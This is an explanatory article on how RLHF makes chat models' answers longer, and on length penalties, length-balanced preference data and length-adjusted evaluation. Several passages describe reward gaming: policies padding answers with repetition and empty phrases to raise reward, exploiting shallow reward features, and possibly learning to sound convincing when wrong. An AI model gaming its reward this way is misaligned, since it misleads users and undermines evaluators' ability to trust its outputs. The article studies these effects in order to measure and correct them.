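# Length penalties and length-balanced preference data in RLHF training

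## How RLHF works and where answer length enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. Developers collect the judgments, fit a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model so that its answers get a high score, called the reward, from the second model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and the method became a standard late stage in building chat assistants. A well-known side effect is that answers tend to get longer. Developers have tried to counter this by balancing the preference data by length, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and limiting length when they select sampled answers for further training.

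A user who asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk can be answered in forty words: "Lower the egg into boiling water and leave it for eleven minutes, then move it to cold water so that it stops cooking. An egg straight from the fridge, or a very large one, may need another minute or so." A 200-word answer might give the same time, then add times for soft and medium yolks, explain why the white sets first, warn about the green ring around an overcooked yolk and finish with a tip on peeling. Both answers are correct. Which one a model learns to give depends on what happens at each stage of training, and is usually not set by any line of code.

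### Example answers and preference pairs

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate them, producing the SFT model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. The SFT model learns its typical answer length from such examples, so its answers tend to be about as long as the ones people wrote.

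Next, labellers create preference pairs by comparing two or more answers to one prompt and marking which is better. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues gave each labeller between four and nine answers to rank. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. The judgments are noisy because their labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller for cost reasons.

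At this stage length depends on what labellers like and on what developers tell them to value. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They gave labellers six qualities to consider, roughly in order of weight, and concision came fifth, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Their criteria put "additional helpful information" third of five and the amount of irrelevant information last, though labellers could give irrelevance more weight in extreme cases. Neither team asked for long answers, but a labeller following either set of instructions has good reason to pick the 200-word egg answer, because the peeling tip is true and helpful additional information.

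### The reward model

People cannot score every answer a training run produces. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 human comparisons, but their reinforcement learning ran for a million summaries. A reward model therefore scores the answers instead. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, and it outputs one number for each pair of prompt and answer.

To turn comparisons into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model gives this probability that a labeller picks the first:

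$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance for each answer, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with chosen answer *y*_w and rejected answer *y*_l, it minimises

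$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Only differences between rewards matter here. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing, so developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the example answers their contractors wrote scored zero on average.

The formula has no term for length. Length gets in through the pairs, and a stripped-down case shows how. Let the reward be a score for content plus α times the answer's length ℓ(*y*), with α starting at zero. A training step on one pair then moves α in proportion to

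$$(1 - p)\,\big(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model currently assigns to the labeller's choice. Pairs in which the longer answer won push α up, and pairs in which the shorter one won push it down. Wide gaps in length push harder than narrow ones. At the outset *p* is close to one half for every pair, so α rises whenever the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones. A real reward model is a neural network with no separate dial for length, but length is about the easiest property of a text to detect, and the same pressure acts on it.

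Some of that pressure may be justified. If labellers chose the long egg answer for its table of times, then length was a proxy for something useful. But the comparison records only which answer won. A reward model fitted to it can base its score on the table, the word count, or both, and the loss barely changes as long as the two occur together in the data.

### PPO and the KL penalty

Once the reward model is trained, developers use it to train the language model itself, now called the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model. At each step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes the answers that scored better than expected more probable and the rest less probable, while keeping each update small. Later algorithms such as GRPO, which compares each answer's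 score with those of other answers to the same prompt, update the policy differently but still need a reward.

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. Stiennon and colleagues used this full reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the policy, π^RL, with its probability under the SFT model, π^SFT. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores can be trusted.

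They also trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked human labellers to compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse even as the predicted preference kept rising, and with the weakest penalties the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

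The KL penalty only weakly holds answers to the SFT model's typical length. Suppose that the SFT model would stop after its 40-word egg answer nine times out of ten. A policy that always continues adds log(1/0.1), about 2.3, to the KL term at that point. The extra text adds nothing more if the policy words it as the SFT model would have. With β at 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the resulting penalty is about 0.12 points of reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.12 corresponds to labellers choosing the longer answer 53% of the time. Even a slight bias towards long answers in the reward model can therefore outweigh the penalty. The score itself also includes no per-word penalty, because the reward model rates the finished answer as a whole.

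The method still worked. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned their largest InstructGPT model from the pretrained GPT-3 model of the same size, and human labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

A simpler way to use a reward model than PPO is best-of-n, which means sampling several answers to the same prompt, scoring them all and keeping the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues did this with 4, 16 or 64 answers each time the model was asked a question, which requires no further training but multiplies the computation for every question. It beat PPO in their tests. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers from their largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO against the same kind of reward model.

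The developer can also fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, as in the SFT stage, so that the model learns to give on the first try the kind of answer it used to produce only once in many. Rejection sampling is the general name for sampling several answers, keeping those that pass a selection rule, and training on them. The rule may be to keep the highest-scoring answer, which is best-of-n, or it may be a threshold or a combination of conditions. Usage varies, and Nakano and colleagues use "rejection sampling" and "best-of-n" interchangeably for selection at answering time.

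Best-of-*n* usually shifts a model's answers less than PPO does. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence between best-of-*n* answers and the original model's as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.2 for 64 samples. Their two final PPO policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18. When both methods reached the same average reward, human labellers found the summaries about equally good.

If longer answers tend to get higher rewards, the winner among 64 sampled answers will tend to be one of the longer ones, and a policy fine-tuned on such winners will write longer answers. Selection can only pick from what the model already produces, so in a single round no winner can be longer than the longest sample. But repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning can shift the whole range of lengths upward.

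### Early reports of longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the influence of length on quality by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their trained models still tended to write summaries near the upper end of that range. The researchers warned that length "could account for much of our quality improvements" and tried to correct for it statistically. The correction lowered the rate at which human labellers preferred the model's summaries to the Reddit users' own by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model, so most of the gain remained.

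A second experiment tested the reward model directly. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and some of these edits made the summary shorter. For those edits, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Across all edits, the figures were close, at 84.1% for people and 82.8% for the model. The gap on shortening edits is hard to explain by labellers valuing fuller summaries, because people usually preferred the shorter version.

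The evidence from web question answering is less direct. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) list WebGPT among earlier work that noticed longer outputs after RLHF, and say this work largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. But the WebGPT paper, by Nakano and colleagues, reports no such growth. When Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train a smaller model on WebGPT's comparison data, however, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

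By 2022, developers were describing the problem in their general-purpose assistants. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated a statement that the outcome could not be predicted accurately, a list of the factors involved and several possible outcomes. A simpler answer would have been that the pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to labellers to reward epistemic humility. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) called the model "often excessively verbose" and attributed this to over-optimisation and to the people who ranked the answers, who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

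### Where a designer can act on length

A developer can first address length in the preference data, either by removing or resampling pairs until the longer answer no longer wins more often than it loses, or by keeping only pairs whose answers have nearly the same length. In the simplified reward above, either step removes the initial push on α. The reward model then has to learn from other differences between the two egg answers, usually with a smaller dataset.

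The developer can also intervene at a second point, between the reward model and PPO, by subtracting a length penalty from the reward score. The reward model stays unchanged, and the policy trains on *r*(*x*, *y*) minus an amount that grows with ℓ(*y*). If the penalty is too small, the 200-word answer to the egg question still scores highest, and if it is too large, "Eleven minutes" does, even though it leaves out the cold water and the fridge. Raising β is a related but less targeted measure, because it holds the policy close to the SFT model in every respect, not just in length.

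Developers who use rejection sampling can also control length when they select sampled answers. They can discard answers over a set length before considering scores, or choose the shortest answer whose score meets a threshold. Under the second rule, the 40-word egg answer goes into the training set whenever its score meets the threshold, even if the 200-word answer scored higher.

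## Length bias and the legitimate value of longer answers

Whether any of these measures improves a model depends on how useful the extra words were. If a penalty removes the times for soft and medium yolks from the 200-word egg answer, it makes the model less helpful if labellers wanted those times, but corrects a fault if they preferred the answer only because it looked thorough.

### What counts as length bias

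Length bias is a judge's or reward model's tendency to favour an answer for its length beyond what its content merits. To test for it, one would keep the prompt and the merit of the content fixed, change only the length, and see whether the score moves. Suppose that *y* and *y*′ answer the same prompt equally well and that *y* is longer. Over many such pairs, the difference

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

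should average zero. A positive average is length bias. A negative average is the opposite error, a bias towards brevity, and a policy trained on it will learn to leave out things that readers need.

Researchers can't observe an answer's merit directly, so they substitute something they can check. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) uses school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, and holds that verbosity alone should never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) treats quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. On this account, a judge who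 picks the longer answer is often responding to the information in it.

That account leaves out what the reader asked for, which matters when a question has a one-fact answer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4, acting as judge, voted for a very long answer, while human voters preferred a much shorter one. The long answer may well have held more information, but the user wanted a decision. Favouring the long answer for its extra discussion is length bias under the definition used here.

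Still, a judge can have good reason to prefer the longer answer to such a question. One test prompt that Singhal and colleagues used was about which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Their SFT model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, the model correctly named iron nails and aluminium nails in its first line, then added more than a hundred words about glass, cups and salt. Any sensible judge would pick the second answer because of that first line. A test for length bias would have to compare the long answer with its first line alone.

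When a prompt asks for a tutorial, longer replies will win most comparisons, and should, because forty words aren't enough to explain how to knit a sock. This makes a correlation between reward and length hard to interpret when it is pooled over many prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss only constrains differences between answers to the same prompt, so the overall level of reward for tutorials relative to one-fact questions is close to arbitrary. A better measure is the within-prompt correlation, which is computed by sampling several answers to each prompt, correlating their rewards with their lengths, and averaging over prompts. It is also closer to what training acts on, since best-of-*n* picks among answers to a single prompt. But even a high within-prompt correlation does not prove bias, because the longest tutorial may be the only one that covers every step.

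The hardest case is a long answer that contains an error. Every added claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 0.98 probability of being right, an answer with four claims has no errors 92% of the time, and an answer with twenty claims only 67% of the time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in answers that a language model wrote from retrieved documents. A GPT-5.1 judge scored how well the documents supported each answer. Concise answers scored higher than verbose ones because they contained fewer claims to verify, and the order reversed once the analysis adjusted for length.

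A judge can defensibly mark long answers down for containing more errors in total, or count errors per claim instead. Which standard is better depends on how much harm an error does. A wrong drug dose ruins an otherwise excellent answer, while a bad tip on peeling eggs hardly matters. The judge is biased only if the surrounding text leads them to miss an error, or to forgive one they would have punished in a short answer.

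### The argument that lengthening is a defect

Many researchers treat longer answers after RLHF as simply a failure. They argue that policies trained with RLHF write longer answers, that most of the reward they gain comes from length, and that length is not quality, so most of the apparent improvement is empty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways in which models raise their reward without doing the task better, states this view strongly. It describes policies that pad their answers with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases, and it cites Singhal and colleagues as the evidence. Singhal and colleagues are more careful. They grant that length "may correspond to greater informativeness", and they measured reward, length and win rates rather than padding itself.

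Their experiments are still the best test of the argument, and much of the later work on length starts from them. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-7B on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT, described earlier, contains answers to web questions with human preference labels. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD contains assistant dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful, so no person labelled the pairs. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04.

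Simulated annotators, rather than people, judged the trained policies. A panel of twelve, all built on OpenAI models ranging from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4, compared answers to 500 held-out prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, SFT model (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in mean reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
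| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The first premise holds in all three settings. The growth on Stack is probably an underestimate, because the researchers cut off generation at 256 tokens and the average answer after PPO was at that limit. Answers also grew, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens, under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

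### How much of the reward gain comes from length

For the second premise Singhal and colleagues introduced a measure called non-length reward gain. They sorted the answers of the SFT model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the difference in mean reward within each bucket, and averaged these differences:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

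Here *n_b* is the combined number of answers from both models in bucket *b*, and *N* is the total across all buckets. Dividing NRG by the overall gain in reward gives the share in the table.

Suppose every 40-word egg answer scores 1 and every 200-word answer scores 2, whichever model wrote it. An SFT model that writes the short version 90% of the time averages 1.1, and a policy that writes it 10% of the time averages 1.9. Reward rises by 0.8, but the non-length gain is zero because scores at each length haven't changed. The WebGPT result is close to this, but on Stack about half of the gain came from answers that scored higher than SFT answers of the same length, so the second premise is only half true there.

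The 2% figure is less precise than it looks. On WebGPT and Stack, few SFT answers were as long as the PPO answers, so there was little to compare within each length bucket. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept the SFT and PPO answers closer in length on WebGPT. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15% on WebGPT, was 57% on Stack and fell to 19% on RLCD. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

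A deeper limitation is that the measure counts the effect of any content that comes with extra length as an effect of length itself. If the 200-word egg answer scores higher because it includes a table of times, the measure counts the whole difference as a length effect, since a 40-word answer has no room for the table. The second premise is therefore about where the reward came from, not whether the reward model was right to give it.

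Other results from the same experiments suggest that reward models often did more than learn the labellers' taste for fuller answers. On WebGPT, the reward model beat the rule "pick the longer answer" by only six percentage points. Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several epochs. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. Where the model was confident and wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher, although the data marked the shorter one as preferred. Some of those labels are surely noise, but a model that had learned only the labellers' taste should not make so many confident mistakes in the same direction.

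### Training on length alone

The third premise, that length is not quality, is true as a general statement. In *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* (2026), for example, a medical question-answering model that wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning per question was more accurate than three fine-tuned versions of it that wrote more. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that the length RLHF adds is worthless.

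Singhal and colleagues tested this by taking the reward model away. They ran PPO with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length *L* was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly *L* tokens gets a reward of 1, an answer half as long gets 0.5, and an answer twice as long gets 0. This reward depends only on length, so only the KL penalty, which still applies, keeps the policy's text sensible.

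As a control, they also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. This lengthens answers without any training, so it shows how much length alone influences the judges. The next table gives each method's simulated win rate against the SFT model, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
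| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the judges showed no detectable preference for the learned reward over the length-only one. Whatever the reward models had learned about content from tens of thousands of preference pairs made no visible difference to the outcome.

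It is less clear what the result implies about length. One reading is that the judges, which are language models, are biased. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated preference may favour long answers. If so, any method that lengthens answers will win, and the length-only policy's wins reflect the judges' bias rather than better answers.

The longest-of-eight control is evidence against this as a full explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, its answers were longer than those of the length-only policy, yet the judges rated them about the same as ordinary SFT answers. Judges who rewarded only length would have ranked them first. On Stack, the control won 57% of comparisons, almost as many as either trained policy, so a preference for length, justified or not, could explain nearly all of the trained policies' gains there. However, the longest of eight SFT answers may be long because it strays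 off topic, which could lower its ratings and hide some of the judges' length bias.

The other interpretation is that under a KL penalty, longer answers contain more useful detail. The policy must reach 156 tokens while staying close to the SFT model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive or degenerate text would incur a larger KL penalty, which pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation. On RLCD, the answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate dropped from 64% to 51%. But the researchers did not test this hypothesis by examining the added text.

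Hu and colleagues offer some support of a different kind. They prompted GPT-4 to write several versions of its answers and had GPT-4 compare each version with the original. The original beat a version that repeated it three times and one filled with broad, unrelated detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. This judge, at least, did not reward length alone. Since GPT-4 also wrote the answers, and human voters disagreed with it about the tweet, the experiment is better evidence about model judges than about what people want.

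The closest human evidence comes from summarisation. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, adjusting for length lowered the win rate by about five percentage points, but most of the improvement remained.

The WebGPT column suggests that each reading is partly right. The policy trained on the learned reward wrote almost twice as much as the length-only policy, 230 tokens against 118, but its win rate was only two points higher. If the judges have any bias towards length, even those two points are suspect. Some change in how the model answered was worth having, but most of the additional text apparently was not. It is fair to call the second hundred tokens a defect, at least to these judges, but the argument is usually applied to the whole increase.

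### Reward models that do not favour length

Singhal and colleagues tested whether RLHF lengthens answers whatever the reward, which would mean the cause lies in the algorithm. They used a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness preference data, where people had marked which answer was less harmful. The model's scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, which makes sense because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO against this reward model did not make answers longer, so the direction of the length effect followed the reward. The policy's outputs eventually started to look strange in other ways, so this reward had other shallow features to exploit.

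Fein and colleagues tested five newer reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each problem, they had a Llama model write a correct solution of about 170 words and an incorrect one of about 180, then rewrite the correct solution in about 480 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is short or long.

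The oldest of the five, a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. It was choosing the longer text and could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The four recent models, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 25 percentage points, and the Allen Institute's model dropped from 81.2% to 56.2%. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Part of the drop may be justified, because a small model's padded rewrite of a good solution is probably a worse explanation, but a reward model should still score it above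 a wrong answer.

The evidence does not show that current reward models generally score longer answers lower. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, Fein and colleagues found positive pooled correlations between reward and length for all four recent models, from 0.27 to 0.47. Pooled correlations have the problem described above, and longer answers in that benchmark may also be better. The correlations nearly disappeared within prompts. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 across 64 sampled answers to each of 512 general instructions, and were all within 0.03 of zero on GSM8K problems.

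Those correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. Better training data probably explains some of the fall, but the older DeBERTa model's correlation was also only 0.17 on the general instructions, so some of it must come from differences in the prompts and sampled answers. A near-zero correlation can also coexist with the large effects on rewritten solutions, because ordinary samples from one model vary much less in length than a solution and its threefold expansion. A developer who adds a length penalty to a recent reward model out of habit may be correcting for a bias that isn't there, or strengthening an existing bias towards brevity.

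### Length and readers' trust

People may have a length bias too, although the discussion so far has treated their preferences as the standard that reward models and simulated judges fall short of. Several experiments have looked for this bias by measuring how much readers trust an AI's answer.

The cleanest experiment is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In it, 179 people saw three language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answer to a given question stayed the same, but the explanation varied across participants. Some saw a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some saw only a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with long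 explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation.

The extra text did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. The rate was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where 0.5 is chance. Because only the explanation changed and correctness was fixed, this comes close to the counterfactual test in the definition, and people failed it. The questions were hard, and most participants had little knowledge to check the answers against.

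Catching a planted error may work differently. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals fifteen reasoning problems with answers from GPT-5, seven of which ended in a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. Participants rejected the wrong answers an estimated 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. The longest answers were only 150 words long. A medium-length answer may give enough reasoning to show that the conclusion doesn't follow, but not so much that readers miss the error. But with seven wrong answers split across three lengths, there were only two or three at each length, so a couple of unusually tricky problems could produce the same pattern.

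Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025), people in Japan chose travel routes with AI advice. Explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters led to more acceptance than those of 50, but length beyond 100 characters (roughly 50 English words) made no further difference, and trust ratings did not vary with length. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), answer length did not predict how far a conversation with a chatbot shifted people's confidence. However, the answers differed by only about 21 words between conditions, and their content changed along with their length.

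The association between length and ratings can be very strong when people grade answers. Assessors in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* rated AI answers about hip replacement against a German medical guideline. With each doubling of an answer's length, the odds of a higher accuracy rating were about 16 times as high. These answers were short, averaging 62 words for GPT-4 and 78 for GPT-4o, and an answer that names more of the guideline's criteria has to be longer. The study could not rule out a halo effect, in which length makes an answer seem more comprehensive than it is.

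None of these experiments asked people to choose between a long and a short answer, as RLHF labellers do, but Steyvers and colleagues' result is still the most worrying for preference data. If labellers who cannot check an answer become more confident in it as its explanation gets longer, careful labelling will not keep length bias out of the reward model, and a policy trained on their choices can learn to be convincing when it is wrong.

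The content of the additional text also seems to matter. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but that people relied less on incorrect answers when the answer gave sources or its explanation was visibly inconsistent. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which had 25 participants per condition, the answers that people accepted as correct were least often wrong when they had seen both the merits and the demerits of each answer. Sources and demerits make answers longer, so a training method that shortens answers without regard to content can remove them along with the padding, leaving readers with less to help them notice mistakes.

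## Judging helpfulness when answers differ in length

If people and models both put more trust in longer answers, neither is a neutral judge of a method that changes length. Suppose a length penalty cuts a policy's average answer from 200 tokens to 120, and judges then prefer the old policy's answers 55% of the time. The win rate alone doesn't show whether the penalty removed useful content, or whether the shorter answers are just as good and the judges share the bias that the penalty was meant to correct.

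Changing the length of a model's answers can greatly change its win rate, even without any training. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer that it also wrote. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. That 41-point difference, from one line in the prompt, is larger than most of the effects that studies of length penalties try to measure.

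### Estimating the result at equal length

The oldest remedy is statistical. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons, using the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. In effect it is the Bradley–Terry model with one extra term:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \varphi \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

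Here θ is a policy's strength and φ measures how closely people's choices follow length. Setting the log ratio to zero in the fitted model gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length.

In a small example, policies A and B answer 200 prompts. On half of them, the two answers are equally long and A wins 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). On the other half, A's answer is twice as long and A wins 75% of the time (3 to 1). The raw win rate is 67.5%. Doubling the length doubled the odds, so φ is 1, and the difference in strength is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With the length term set to zero, the model predicts a 60% win rate for A.

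In this example, one could have looked only at the half of the comparisons in which the answers were equally long. The regression is useful when few pairs match exactly in length, but then the result depends on the assumed shape of the relationship between length and preference. If A's answer had been twice as long on every prompt, these comparisons could not have separated A's strength from the effect of length. Stiennon and colleagues eased this problem by fitting one model to comparisons among many policies, which assumes that length has the same effect for all of them.

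In "Learning to summarize from human feedback," adjusting for length took about five points off the human preference for the trained policies over Reddit users' summaries. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the larger policy and its SFT model. The paper also plots quality at different summary lengths, a check that relies less on the regression, and the larger policy beat both the SFT model and the Reddit summaries across the range.

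Their results on news articles show how much the assumed effect of length can matter. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, and the researchers estimated how ratings rose with length for each source separately. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher for the larger policy's summaries, which averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 points higher for the human-written reference summaries, which averaged 314. Simply copying the article's first three sentences gave summaries of 475 characters that scored 6.23, compared with 5.54 for the references. Adjusting the copied summaries to 314 characters with their own slope of 0.34 points per 100 characters lowers their score to 5.68 and removes four fifths of their lead. Using the references' slope instead gives about 6.0 and leaves two thirds of the lead.

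Lee, Phatale and colleagues (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024) used a similar adjustment to compare RLHF with a variant in which a language model labels the preference pairs. People judged the final policies. Summaries averaged 164 characters after training on AI feedback, 161 after training on human feedback and 132 for the SFT model. For each pair of policies, Lee and colleagues fitted a regression on the length ratio and used it to predict the win rate for summaries of equal length.

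| Comparison, judged by people | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback vs SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback vs SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI vs human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback vs SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback vs SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI vs human feedback | 52% | 50% |

Both trained policies still beat the SFT model after the adjustment. But on summaries it removed more than half of their margin over 50%, for a length difference of about 30 characters, or five or six words. This may reflect the task as much as the raters, since six words can hold another fact from the post in a summary this short. In dialogue the adjustment hardly mattered. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement over the SFT model after the correction.

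Lee and colleagues call their method imperfect because it assumes the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. They would rather train all the policies to write answers of similar length in the first place.

### Asking raters to allow for length

Researchers can also change what they ask labellers. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise whole novels and asked labellers to judge each summary relative to its length. Given summaries of 100 and 200 tokens, for example, labellers were to pick the one that made better use of its token budget. The team wanted to keep the policy from always writing the longest summary allowed. They found that length had an insignificant effect on quality in their data, so they made no statistical correction. They also set hard limits, from 128 tokens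 for a single passage to 384 for the highest levels of the book, and cut off anything longer before labellers saw it.

Unlike a regression applied afterwards, this instruction also affects training, because the reward model learns from the same judgments. But it depends on raters following it. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident, and raters with the same tendency may not be able to ignore length when asked.

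The instruction also leaves open how long an answer should be. That is reasonable for a book summary, where someone else has usually set the length, but for a chat assistant, the right length is part of what the user needs. The 40-word and 200-word egg answers may each be as good as an answer of that length can be. Raters would then have to judge them equal, even though the user wants only one of them.

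### Comparing models at the same length

The most direct approach is to compare only answers of the same length, but few pairs qualify. *reWordBench* (2025), a study of reward model robustness, tested whether a regularised reward model won only by encouraging longer answers. It kept pairs that differed by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs per setting. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the regularised model's answers won 58%, 57% and 52% of the comparisons in three settings. Samples of that size have standard errors of three to five points, so the last result is indistinguishable from a tie and the other two are not much more certain. Prompts on which two models write equally long answers may also be unusual, for example because they ask for a single fact.

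It is easier to match average lengths, by saving several versions of each policy during training and comparing versions whose answers have about the same mean length. This keeps all the prompts, but policies with equal averages can still differ greatly in length on individual prompts. For example, a policy that wrote 400 words about eggs and 40 about knitting a sock could have the same average as one that sensibly gave the longer answer to the knitting question.

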